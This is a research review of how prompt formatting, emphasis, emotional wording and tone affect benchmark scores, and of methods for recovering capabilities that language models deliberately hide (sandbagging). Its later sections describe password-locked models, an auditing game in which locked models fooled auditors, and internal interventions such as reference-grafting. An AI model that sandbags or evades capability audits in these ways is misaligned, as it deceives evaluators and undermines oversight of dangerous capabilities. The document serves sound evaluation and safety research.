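| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.70 | 51.70 | 61.76 |

Capitalizing the whole prompt changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and lowered it in five of the seven models. Capitalizing only the correct answer raised accuracy in all seven, by up to 15.3 points. One would expect this if the gains came from a hint. But the comparison is imperfect, because capitalizing the whole prompt makes no part of it stand out.

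The gains also depended on the type of question. On SQuAD, where the answer was capitalized within a passage, Llama-3.1-8B gained less than a point, compared with 14.8 on MMLU-Pro. A capitalized option is easy to pick out from a short list, and a model with even a slight preference for it would score higher. Most models chose the correct option less often when it was in alternating case, possibly because it looked like a mistake, so they don't simply choose whatever looks different.

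A further test, on programming problems, showed no clearer benefit. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 11.9% to 17.0% with targets in capitals, but it rose to the same 17.0% with the whole prompt in lowercase, which emphasizes nothing.

Capitalizing a wrong option would show whether capitals act as a hint. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly without capitals, and capitals make it switch to the capitalized option on 15% of the questions where it would have chosen something else. Capitalizing the correct option raises its score to 66%, because it switches on 15% of the questions it had wrong. Capitalizing a wrong option lowers its score to 51%, because it abandons 15% of its correct answers. If the experimenter chooses which option to capitalize at random, the model averages about 55%, which is lower than its score without capitals.

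To test whether capitals can help without leaking the answer, experimenters should emphasize words in the question, such as MIXTURE and COMPOUND, using a rule or a separate model that cannot see the answer key. Capitalizing randomly chosen words as a control would show how much of any gain comes from the mere presence of capitals. Until someone runs these tests, the 8.95-point gain is not a reason to think that ordinary tests underestimate models. On a test of weapons knowledge, capitals placed using the answer key could make a model look more dangerous than it is.

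### Other changes of format

The 76-point swing mentioned earlier comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) notes that this was the largest variation, on tasks from one collection. It is a poor estimate of what an evaluator would see on a standard test today.

Typical changes are much smaller. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, tried 24 reasonable prompts on each model. Scores on the older MMLU generally varied by 4% to 5%, with a maximum of 10.98%. The prompt format mattered less on MMLU-Pro, where scores varied by about 2%, with a maximum of 3.74%.

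Even a space can change a benchmark score. Many evaluators end a multiple-choice prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities the model gives each letter. The space before the letter can be part of the letter's token or a separate token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.93% on MMLU when the space was part of the token and 61.47% when it was separate. Including the space in the token also brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, reducing the average mismatch from 2.58% to 0.50%. The model and questions were the same, so the lower score reflects how the evaluator read out the answer.

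Putting the answer options before the question lowered the score much further, from 61.47% to 44.52%. This agrees with the earlier evidence on causal attention and suggests that evaluators should consider the order of a prompt before its typography.

Instructions about the form of the answer also matter. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark. They asked each question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt told the model to write "The correct answer is" followed by its choice, and another omitted that instruction.

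Without the instruction, the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points, and for GPT-4o mini it fell by 12.1. But the share that they answered correctly at least 51 times barely changed. The instruction made the models more consistent without clearly increasing the number of questions that they could usually answer. Consistency matters for misuse because a malicious user who can't check the answers needs more than one success in many attempts.

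### Raising attention inside the model

Anyone with access to a model's internals can raise its attention to chosen words directly. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, do this by adding a constant B to the model's raw attention scores for the tokens of an instruction. When the model converts these scores into weights, this multiplies the instruction's weight by eᴮ before everything is rescaled to add up to one. If the instruction had a share p of the attention, its new share is:

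p′ = p eᴮ / (p eᴮ + 1 − p)

If an instruction has 10% of the attention, B = 1 raises its share to about 23%, and B = 3 raises it to about 69%, which cuts the share left for everything else from 90% to about 31%. The model may then follow the instruction but ignore details it needs to answer the question. Guardieiro and colleagues predict this failure from a simplified theory in which instructions compete with the rest of the prompt. On 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B, their method matched or beat ordinary prompting and the earlier methods they tried.

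SpotLight adds weight to an instruction only when the instruction's share of the model's attention is below a set minimum. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (2025) reports that the method improved instruction following without reducing the model's other abilities. Guardieiro and colleagues found that SpotLight could make answers less relevant. They attribute this to the fixed minimum taking too much attention from the user's question.

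Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, compared visible emphasis with changes inside the model. One of their tests, CounterFact, gives an old fact, then a new fact that contradicts it, and checks whether the model's answer follows the new one. They emphasized the new fact in several ways. Their own method, SEKA, alters the vectors that the model compares when it computes attention. An earlier method, PASTA, reduces the weight on everything outside the marked text in selected parts of the model. These are the scores, out of 100:

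| Emphasis on the new fact | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.04 | 37.56 | 55.04 |
| Double asterisks around the text | 56.24 | 45.52 | 57.56 |
| PASTA | 92.70 | 76.84 | 78.36 |
| SEKA | 99.08 | 98.92 | 98.04 |

The asterisks, which commonly mark bold text, helped the Qwen models more than Gemma. Changing attention directly was far more effective in all three models. Visible emphasis is therefore a weak, indirect way to control attention, and a model may still be using parts of its prompt poorly even if capitals have little effect.

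The experimenters emphasized the sentence that contained the wanted answer, so a high score here shows that the model will follow marked text over what it learned in training, not that it has hidden knowledge. The choice of text also mattered in a second experiment, in which the model had to find an answer in one of 30 passages. Applying SEKA to the middle passages greatly improved results when the answer was there, but applying it to all 30 did not solve the problem and sometimes made it slightly worse.

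Evaluators inside a company could use attention steering on any of its models, and anyone who downloads an open model could use it on that model. Someone using a closed model through a website can add emphasis only with capitals, asterisks and words. Whether a test of plausible misuse should include attention steering therefore depends on how the developer plans to release the model.

### Importance, emotion and tips

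People often write more carefully when someone tells them a task matters, and a model trained on their text could imitate this. Prompts that use urgent wording, promises of money or threats rely on the same idea.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) published an influential early report, *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*. They wrote 11 sentences, including "This is very important to my career", and added them to the end of prompts for six models. They reported relative improvements of 8.00% on Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple tasks, and 115% on harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection.

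Both figures match the results for the best of the 11 sentences, chosen after the researchers had the scores. These are the averages across the six models:

| Tasks | Original prompt | Average of 11 sentences | Best of 11 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, no examples | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

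When the prompt contained no examples, adding a typical sentence of emphasis improved the results by less than half a point. GPT-4's average on Instruction Induction fell from 80.75 to 78.96. The gain is larger when the prompt includes five examples, but selecting the best of 11 results would produce an apparent improvement even if none of the sentences had any effect.

The 115% figure also depends on very low starting scores. It is the average of two relative gains, one from 10.16 to 11.92 and one from 2.39 to 7.47, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert level. The second gain comes from automatically written prompts, which worked poorly to begin with.

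The researchers also asked 106 people to judge GPT-4's answers to open-ended requests, and found that ratings of quality, truthfulness and responsibility improved by an average of 10.9%. This could reflect a real change in how the model writes, but an answer can seem more careful to a reader without showing any new ability.

More recent work found that emotional prompts had little average effect. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before each question, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" They tested six emotions with three models on six benchmarks, including mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Most changes were close to zero. Results varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

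Stronger wording made little difference. On medical exam questions, the researchers compared "I am afraid", "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", did the same for the other emotions, and found no consistent trend. Sentences written by human volunteers led to the same conclusion as those written by GPT-4o.

The position of the emotional sentence also mattered little. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original in all four models tested, whether the sentence came before, within or after the question. Paraphrasing the problems lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 7.8 points. This suggests that the wording of the question affects accuracy more than an emotional remark does, although some of the paraphrases may have made the problems less clear.

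*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel and Liang, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. It tested joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity, and found that positive wording made answers more accurate and less toxic. Positive wording also made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user, so adding encouragement could lower scores on questions with a false premise.

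Interest in promising models tips grew after a social media post proposed that doing so improves their answers. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) compared offers of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 for "a perfect response", using GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2. It also tested the sentence "I won't tip by the way", which is a useful control because it mentions money without offering any. If a refusal to tip changes the score as much as an offer does, the promise of a reward can't explain the change. Varying the amount is a second check, because a real response to incentives should generally grow with the reward.

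### Average effects and single questions

Studies of politeness show that small experiments can easily disagree. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, wrote 50 questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones. The 4-point difference equals two questions out of 50, so a different set of questions could easily have given another result.

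*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found the opposite tendency on six MMLU subjects. Neutral or very polite prompts produced higher accuracy than very rude ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, but few of the individual differences were statistically significant. Llama 4 Scout, for instance, scored 1.93 points higher on professional law with neutral prompts than with very rude ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect on any subject.

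Repeated runs help show whether such differences are larger than chance variation. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-4o the same 570 questions ten times in each tone. Accuracy averaged 88.63% with flattering prompts and 88.47% with very polite ones. Across the ten identical runs with very polite prompts, it ranged from 87.72% to 89.82%. That range is more than ten times the difference between the two averages.

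Averages can be nearly identical even when results on individual questions change a lot. In their study of graduate-level science questions, Meincke and colleagues also compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two prompts at any of the three standards used. GPT-4o mini scored 6.6 points higher with "Please" at one standard.

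But on one question, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 points between the two prompts, and on another by 63 points in the opposite direction. With 100 attempts per prompt, differences this large are very unlikely to be sampling noise, even though the researchers picked the most extreme of 198 questions. Across all the questions, the changes mostly canceled out.

A small change inside the model can move its score on one question by 60 points. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero, so when two options are almost tied, as on the questions most sensitive to option order, a slight shift can reverse most of the 100 answers. Such a swing shows that the model is uncertain about the question, not that polite wording released knowledge that a command had blocked.

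Zhao and colleagues tested whether these effects are predictable. They tried all six emotions on each training question and recorded which ones led to a correct answer. They then trained a small network to choose an emotion from the text of a new question. On five benchmarks, the network's choices matched or modestly beat the average result from using one fixed emotion throughout. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the differences between questions are more than noise. However, they did not train a similar network to choose among six unemotional sentences, so the gains may not have come from the emotion.

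Adding "IMPORTANT" or a plea for help to every question in a broad test of hazardous knowledge will therefore probably change the total score very little. The effect is less clear for an agent task that depends on one or two difficult decisions, because there are fewer answers over which changes in wording can cancel out. The effect on refusals is also uncertain, because the benchmarks in these studies mostly contain harmless questions that a model has no reason to decline. Zhao and colleagues caution that emotional wording could have larger effects in conversations where safety is at stake.

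## Whether prompts can recover a capability suppressed on purpose

Repeating or reordering a prompt can help a model use it better, but a sandbagging model may already process the whole prompt correctly. It may even compute the right answer internally and then give a different one. Repeating the question gives such a model nothing it lacks, so a prompt can restore its performance only by changing whatever causes the suppression.

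*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a model could come to hide a capability. The model might underperform strategically, or a dishonest developer might train it to fool outside testers. A developer might also cause this by accident, by trying to remove dangerous knowledge but only stopping the model from showing it. Sandbagging can be harder to recognize than an open refusal because it can look like an ordinary mistake.

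### Models with a known hidden ability

A low score alone doesn't show whether an ability is missing or hidden. Researchers therefore build password-locked models, which they train to underperform unless a set phrase appears in the prompt. Taylor and colleagues credit the technique to a 2024 study led by Greenblatt, who later ran the filler experiments. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so researchers can measure how much of the hidden ability another method brings back:

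share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 30% when locked and 80% with the password, a prompt that raises the locked score to 55% recovers half the gap.

Taylor and colleagues required that a password give no information about how to solve the task. In this respect, the password is like repeating, reordering or emphasizing a prompt, but it works only because someone trained the model to respond to it.

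### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could find locked models among honest ones. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four auditors had to identify the locked ones without knowing how the red team had made them.

Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated a much smaller one without the password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks. With the password, its score rose from 31% to 58% on a set of hacking challenges and from 75% to 90% on the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, where the password raised its score from 28% to 41%. The other three models did not underperform on purpose, but the red team had given them odd features to arouse suspicion.

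The auditors had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try prompts and examine internal vectors. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. This was their confidence that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Description | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Locked on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
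| Baobab | Honest, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly without training the models, and two with training. Coin tosses would get two and a half right on average. Before they could train the models, the auditors concluded that only Cedar was safe to deploy. Their stated confidence was probably exaggerated, because winning required at least 90% confidence on every locked model.

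The auditors did better in an easier practice game, where the honest models had no distracting features. They caught one of the two locked models and didn't accuse any honest ones. The two games involved only one team and ten models, so they can't give a reliable error rate, but they show that a determined developer could defeat a serious audit.

### Sixteen prompts

Most of the auditors' conclusions in the first phase came from prompting. They tried worked examples and 16 additions to the system prompt:

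- Five urged the model to do well. One offered 1,000 points for a correct answer and took away 500 for a wrong one, and another described students who expected the model to fail on purpose.
- Three asked the model to answer as a famous expert, such as the physicist Richard Feynman.
- Three contained a prayer or passages from the Psalms.
- Three told the model to underperform.
- Two claimed that an administrator had lifted limits on its performance.

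The auditors included irrelevant and harmful prompts because they expected a gain from them to be suspicious, since an honest model has no obvious reason to improve after reading a psalm. But honest models often improved with unrelated text, and each responded to different prompts. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. An 8-point gain on the hacking challenges correctly drew attention to Oak, but many other gains were false alarms.

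After the game, the researchers ran the prompts again with up to 200 questions per task and three runs of each. On average, prompts helped no more on tasks where a model was sandbagging than on tasks where it wasn't. The results were informative only when the researchers compared each model with its version from before the red team's training. Prompts generally improved locked models more than their originals, but an outside auditor would rarely have the original.

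Worked examples also produced a gain that was clearly an artifact of the prompt. Showing Maple one transcript of a won game of tic-tac-toe raised its success rate from 5% to 48%, which the auditors took as strong evidence of sandbagging. But the computer opponent always responded the same way, so Maple could win by copying the moves in the transcript. The transcript also showed Maple how to enter moves correctly.

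The five prompts that urged more effort are the study's closest match to the words of emphasis that other researchers tried on ordinary benchmarks. The main results pool these five with the other prompts, so they don't show exactly how well emphasis worked, but a broad search through such wording failed to expose Cedar.

Prompts worked better on models that had been locked less carefully. In the practice game, telling a model to be "helpful, harmless and honest" reliably restored its performance on programming problems without affecting the original model, though the researchers discovered this only afterwards. The same wording raised another locked model's score on GPQA Diamond by 10 points, but the gain didn't consistently appear in repeat runs. Early versions of the models for the final game also improved greatly when prompts included worked examples, so the red team changed how it trained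 them. Cedar therefore resists prompts partly because the red team worked to make it resistant, and suppression that arose by accident might be easier to overcome.

### Training on one correct demonstration

When the auditors could train the models, they took one transcript per task, showing a stronger model solving a problem that the tested model had found difficult. They trained the tested model on that transcript many times and kept the version that scored best.

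This worked on both locked models. Cedar then scored higher than it did with its password. The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, but the researchers later found that this training raised its score by about 35 points.

That gain is much larger than the 13 points Oak's password restored. It would have raised Oak's score to about 63%, above the original Llama model's 56%, so the training did more than remove the lock. Keeping the best-scoring version also inflates the apparent gain for both honest and locked models. Baobab improved by 10 points on GPQA Diamond, and a small Llama model that the auditors knew to be honest improved by 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard.

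A gain after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was hiding a capability, but it still shows that the model can reach the higher score with very little help. That may matter more for a dangerous-capability evaluation. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training to remove possible sandbagging, but consider it less reliable for detecting sandbagging.

Training Cedar on one task usually improved its performance on others, but training Oak on reasoning or programming problems did not improve its hacking score. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't restore performance either. For open-ended work such as scientific research, evaluators may have no correct demonstration to train a model on.

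### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a more resistant type, circuit-broken models, which are trained further to disrupt their internal vectors when the password is absent. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities in that study, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever possible.

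Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, tested two kinds of prompting on models from that study. One gives the model five questions with correct answers. The other, called prefill, writes the start of the model's reply so that it commits to giving the correct answer. These are the accuracy figures, in percent, for locked versions of two Mistral models, one of them (Instruct) trained to follow instructions:

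| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, Instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. On the password-locked models, both kinds of prompt worked much better than fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the success of one-demonstration training. The difference may come from the demonstrations, which Niyigaba and colleagues took from MMLU, a general test. Taylor and colleagues had found that training on the wrong task can leave a lock in place. The fine-tuning results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points in one case. The table is good evidence that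 prompts can open some locks, but weak evidence that they work better than fine-tuning on well-chosen examples.

Neither prompt is a salience manipulation, and some companies' interfaces don't allow prefill.

The same prompts were much less consistent on models that had simply received an instruction to underperform. One of the tests was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. These are the percentages answered correctly:

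| Model | Told to underperform | With prefill | With five examples | After LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.8 | 28.3 | 19.9 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3 | 60.8 | 63.8 | 48.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.8 | 33.3 | 48.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.5 | 17.0 | 22.4 | 57.9 |

Prefill and five examples each roughly doubled Qwen's score. But prefill lowered GPT-OSS's score by more than 15 points, and five examples lowered Mistral's by about 5. An evaluator who tried only these prompts on Llama would have concluded that it knew very little about the subject, yet fine-tuning on just four demonstrations raised its score to almost 58%.

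### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers with access to a model's internal vectors can try to remove the suppression directly. Le and colleagues first compare the vectors of a locked model with and without its password. The average difference gives a direction v, with length one. For any internal vector h, the product hᵀv measures its position along that direction. Their method, reference-grafting, replaces this position with t\*, the average position when the model is unlocked:

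h′ = h − (hᵀv)v + t\*v

Le and colleagues apply this at a few layers and leave the rest of each vector unchanged. In a small Qwen model, the average position was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As they gradually moved the position from the locked value to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for more than half of the distance and then rose steeply, with the midpoint of the rise at about +31. Setting the position to zero often failed because accuracy was still low at that point.

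The threshold may also matter for prompts, although Le and colleagues didn't test this. If wording acts on the same internal switch, a prompt could move the model a third of the way toward its unlocked state without improving its score. The lack of a small gain would then be only weak evidence that a stronger intervention would fail.

Across 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reference-grafting closed 94% to 101% of the gap between scores with and without the password on school science questions. Fine-tuning closed 90% to 103%. A figure above 100% means the model did slightly better than with its password. Changing a randomly chosen direction closed almost none of the gap. On the released password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting closed 94% and 99% of the gap for the two Mistral models but only 44% for Gemma-2-9B.

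An auditor would not normally have the password needed to calculate t\*. Le and colleagues unlocked a model on harmless school science questions and used the measurements from those questions to recover about 90% of its hidden performance on WMDP. Without a password, a substitute recovered only about 28%. *Activation Flow* (2026) uses correct answers to 40 questions instead of unlocked examples. It raised the average accuracy of six suppressed models from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning and 92% for the honest versions.

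Niyigaba and colleagues looked for the attention heads that change when a model underperforms. Each layer has several heads, which calculate separate sets of attention weights. The researchers measured which heads' outputs normally vary together, found the heads that lost the most of these connections when the model was told to underperform, and set their outputs to zero just before the answer. This raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on MMLU from 24.3% to 53.0%, while switching off randomly chosen heads gave 22.4%. When the researchers told the models to answer honestly, the same intervention lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points in any of the four models. An extended version, which also trains a small number of parameters in those heads, reached about 52% on both password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. To find the right heads without a password, the researchers used the same model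 with prefill as their example of honest behavior, so a prompt that only partly works can still help a stronger method.

Suppressed capabilities remain difficult to recover in circuit-broken models. Neither grafting nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the gap on one that Le and colleagues built. On the released version from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting appeared to recover 89% when they scored only the answer letter. But much of the text the model then wrote was incoherent, and recovery was 35% on a measure that required coherent answers. A multiple-choice score can therefore overstate how much usable ability an intervention has restored.

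### Reordering, repetition and capitals

Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, directly tested reordering on models that were instructed to underperform but had no password lock. Three small models answered 2,000 ten-option MMLU-Pro questions with the options in their original order, and again with the options rotated.

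Only Llama-3-8B followed the instruction to a significant degree. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, mainly because it chose certain positions too often. It picked option E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after rotation, although the text of that option had changed. After rotation, its accuracy was 72.1% when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

The 72.1% accuracy is a prompt artifact and can't measure recovered ability, because it is almost twice the model's honest accuracy. An evaluator who rotated each question's correct answer through every position would expect the lucky and unlucky placements largely to cancel out. Reordering was more useful as a warning sign, since it showed that the model's preference for E didn't depend on the options' content. However, a more capable model could spread its wrong answers evenly across positions, and Cacioli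 suggests that this sign may become less useful as models improve.

A score well below chance can also suggest that a model knows the answers and avoids them, since a model that knows nothing should get about 10% of ten-option questions right. In Cacioli's pilot study, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), an instruction to choose the least likely answer cut Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on economics questions from 54.6% to 2.4%. But when told simply to underperform, none of the three models scored significantly below 10% in any subject, so the absence of such a score doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

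In the pilot, Cacioli also told the models that they were taking a high-stakes test, which changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points in any subject. Cacioli didn't combine that wording with the instruction to underperform, so the result doesn't show whether emphasis can counteract suppression.

There appears to be no published test of whole-prompt repetition on a password-locked model. The auditing game did not test repetition, and although some of its 16 prompts contained capitals, the auditors did not test the effect of capitals separately. The nearest evidence gives little reason to expect repetition or emphasis to work reliably. A locked model performs well once the prompt includes the password, even when the question appears only once and without emphasis, so poor access to the question evidently doesn't explain its low score without the password.

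Repetition or capitals could still work by making a prompt unlike those on which the model learned to underperform. The auditors tried unusual system prompts for the same reason. If repetition works this way, an irrelevant passage of similar length should help about as much as a second copy of the question. Even typography can matter, since Oak's password was a small difference in the prompt's formatting. But an evaluator would have found it only by luck, because the red team could have chosen almost anything else.

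### Whether trained locks resemble real sandbagging

The main objection to all of these experiments is that someone deliberately created the suppression. A password-locked model has learned a fixed rule for when to perform badly, but a model that underperformed to serve a goal of its own might adapt to the evaluator's methods. It might also perform well during training to avoid being changed, then underperform again later.

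Taylor and colleagues accept much of this objection. They think password-locked models may be easier to elicit than real sandbagging models, and they urge caution about the success of training on a single demonstration. But their test may have been too hard in another respect, because a model without a trained-in rule might have to reason about when and how to underperform, and auditors could notice that reasoning if the model wrote it out. They also think sandbagging by today's models would probably be detectable at least some of the time, unless someone had trained the models to hide it, but they offer no strong assurance.

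Le and colleagues tried to make the suppression somewhat more natural. They rewarded a model for wrong answers when the prompt suggested an evaluation and for correct answers otherwise, and varied the wording so that no fixed phrase triggered the wrong answers. Grafting recovered 99% of the gap when the model gave a single-letter answer. But when they trained a version to write freely, in three of the four usable runs no intervention worked while keeping the text fluent. It is still unknown whether these interventions would work on suppression that arises without such training.

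They also found that the internal direction depends on how the model was suppressed. A direction taken from a model told to underperform recovered almost nothing in a model trained to underperform, even though directions transferred well between subjects such as school science and hazardous biology. A prompt that works on a model told to underperform may therefore fail on one trained to do so, and success on either would be weak evidence about unintended suppression.

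## Telling a latent capability from an artifact of the prompt

Researchers who lock a model's ability behind a password know what the model can do, so they can check whether a prompt has restored that ability. An evaluator who repeats a test prompt and sees the score rise doesn't have a known ability to compare it with. The higher score may be closer to the model's real ability, or it may come from a hint, a change in answer format or a few lucky guesses. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as being able to do the task.

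### Average success and best success

In *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a model has a capability, roughly, if its average performance over many questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and doesn't depend on small changes in wording.

The phrase can also mean that the model succeeds with the best prompt that a realistic user could find. The two meanings can rank models differently. In this invented example, two models take the same test with five phrasings of the instructions, and the figures are percentages of correct answers:

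| Model | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Phrasing 4 | Phrasing 5 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 62 | 58 | 61 | 59 | 60 | 62 |
| B | 41 | 45 | 38 | 43 | 78 | 49 | 78 |

Model A scores 11 points higher on average, but anyone who knows about phrasing 5 can use it to get a score from model B that is 16 points higher than model A's best.

*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's score can depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. The study tested 16 open models on ten simple language tasks, with about 240 valid GPT-3.5 paraphrases of the instructions for each task. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first with 74% correct when every model used its best instruction. Averaged over all the instructions, they scored 17% and 15%.

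Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average score across prompt wordings for companies presenting a new model, and the best score for someone building an application around one fixed instruction. A malicious user is more like the application builder, because they need only one wording that works. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, uses both measures.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every benchmark score already assumes some theory of what it means to be capable, usually without stating it. The simplest theory they discuss, adapted from the testing of people, is:

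φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the model's score on question *i*, θᵢ is its ability to answer that question, s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by the wording xᵢ, and εᵢ is random error. To infer ability from scores, Jo and Wilson have to assume that the shifts average to zero over all the natural ways of asking the question. They point out that a benchmark normally has only one wording per question, and that the same people or process usually produced all the wordings, so the shifts may not cancel.

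In this theory, a gain from repetition is part of s, a disturbance to average away. It would also have little effect on the average, because few people naturally send a prompt twice. An evaluator worried about misuse instead wants to know the largest positive shift that a plausible user could cause. Jo and Wilson don't think one theory is best for every purpose. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators record what a higher score should mean and which sources of variation they average over or hold fixed. For a dangerous-capability test, the card could state that the reported result is the highest score from three listed prompts, including a repeated one.

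Evaluators have to limit which prompts count, because the right prompt can produce almost any answer. In their UK AISI article *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note that putting the correct answer in the prompt gives a score of 100% but shows nothing about how a model would do on unseen questions. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin describe a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly replies "57", but it hasn't added the two numbers.

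The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". They use "tries" in a thin sense that doesn't require intentions, and suggest testing whether a model is trying by changing the prompt. The output should change when the right answer changes and stay the same when it doesn't. If a model is really adding 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its reply from 57 to 58, while rewording the question as "the sum of 23 and 34" should still produce 57. A model instructed to answer 57 fails this test, because its reply stays the same when the numbers change.

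The test also works for salience manipulations. Suppose a model correctly chooses "air" as the mixture when the evaluator repeats the chemistry question. If the evaluator then replaces "salt" with "seawater" and "air" with "methane", the model should switch to seawater, which is now the only mixture. Rephrasing the question or moving the capital letters to a different option should not change the answer, so a model that picks whichever option is capitalized would fail.

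### Spurious, real and trade-off failures

METR approaches the problem by asking why a model failed. Its guidelines divide failures into three classes and tell evaluators how to treat each one:

| Class | Description | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
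| Real | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave the failure, after trying to fix such problems on practice tasks |
| Trade-off | Easy to fix here, but the fix may cause trouble elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it as if it were spurious, or fix it on practice tasks and leave what remains |

METR describes spurious failures as ones that have little to do with underlying capability, that a small change in training or software can fix, and for which the fix works almost everywhere. Trouble using earlier context is hard to classify this way, because METR lists it as a real failure but repeating the prompt might fix it.

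Repeating the prompt is a small change, since it takes one line of code, but whether it works almost everywhere depends on the model. Leviathan and colleagues found no significant losses in their 70 comparisons, which fits the description of a spurious failure. Two small models did worse on MMLU with a repeated prompt, and for them the same problem looks more like a trade-off.

Whether losing track of earlier text counts as a lack of capability depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a model gets a chemistry problem wrong because it lost track of the question, that doesn't show it is bad at chemistry. But keeping track of earlier text is a large part of analyzing long contracts, so a model that needs to see everything twice is worse at that task.

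METR also lists difficulty with mental arithmetic as a real failure when the model can't avoid doing it. When Greenblatt repeated the problems in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic score rose from about 46% to 60%. Repetition was an easy, general fix for the additional problems the model solved, but the 40% it still missed have no such fix, at least without written reasoning. So it makes more sense to classify failures by what fixes them than by their symptoms.

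METR's guidelines also support this reading where they ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. An evaluator who knew that repeating the prompt added 14 points could hardly sign that declaration while reporting the lower score.

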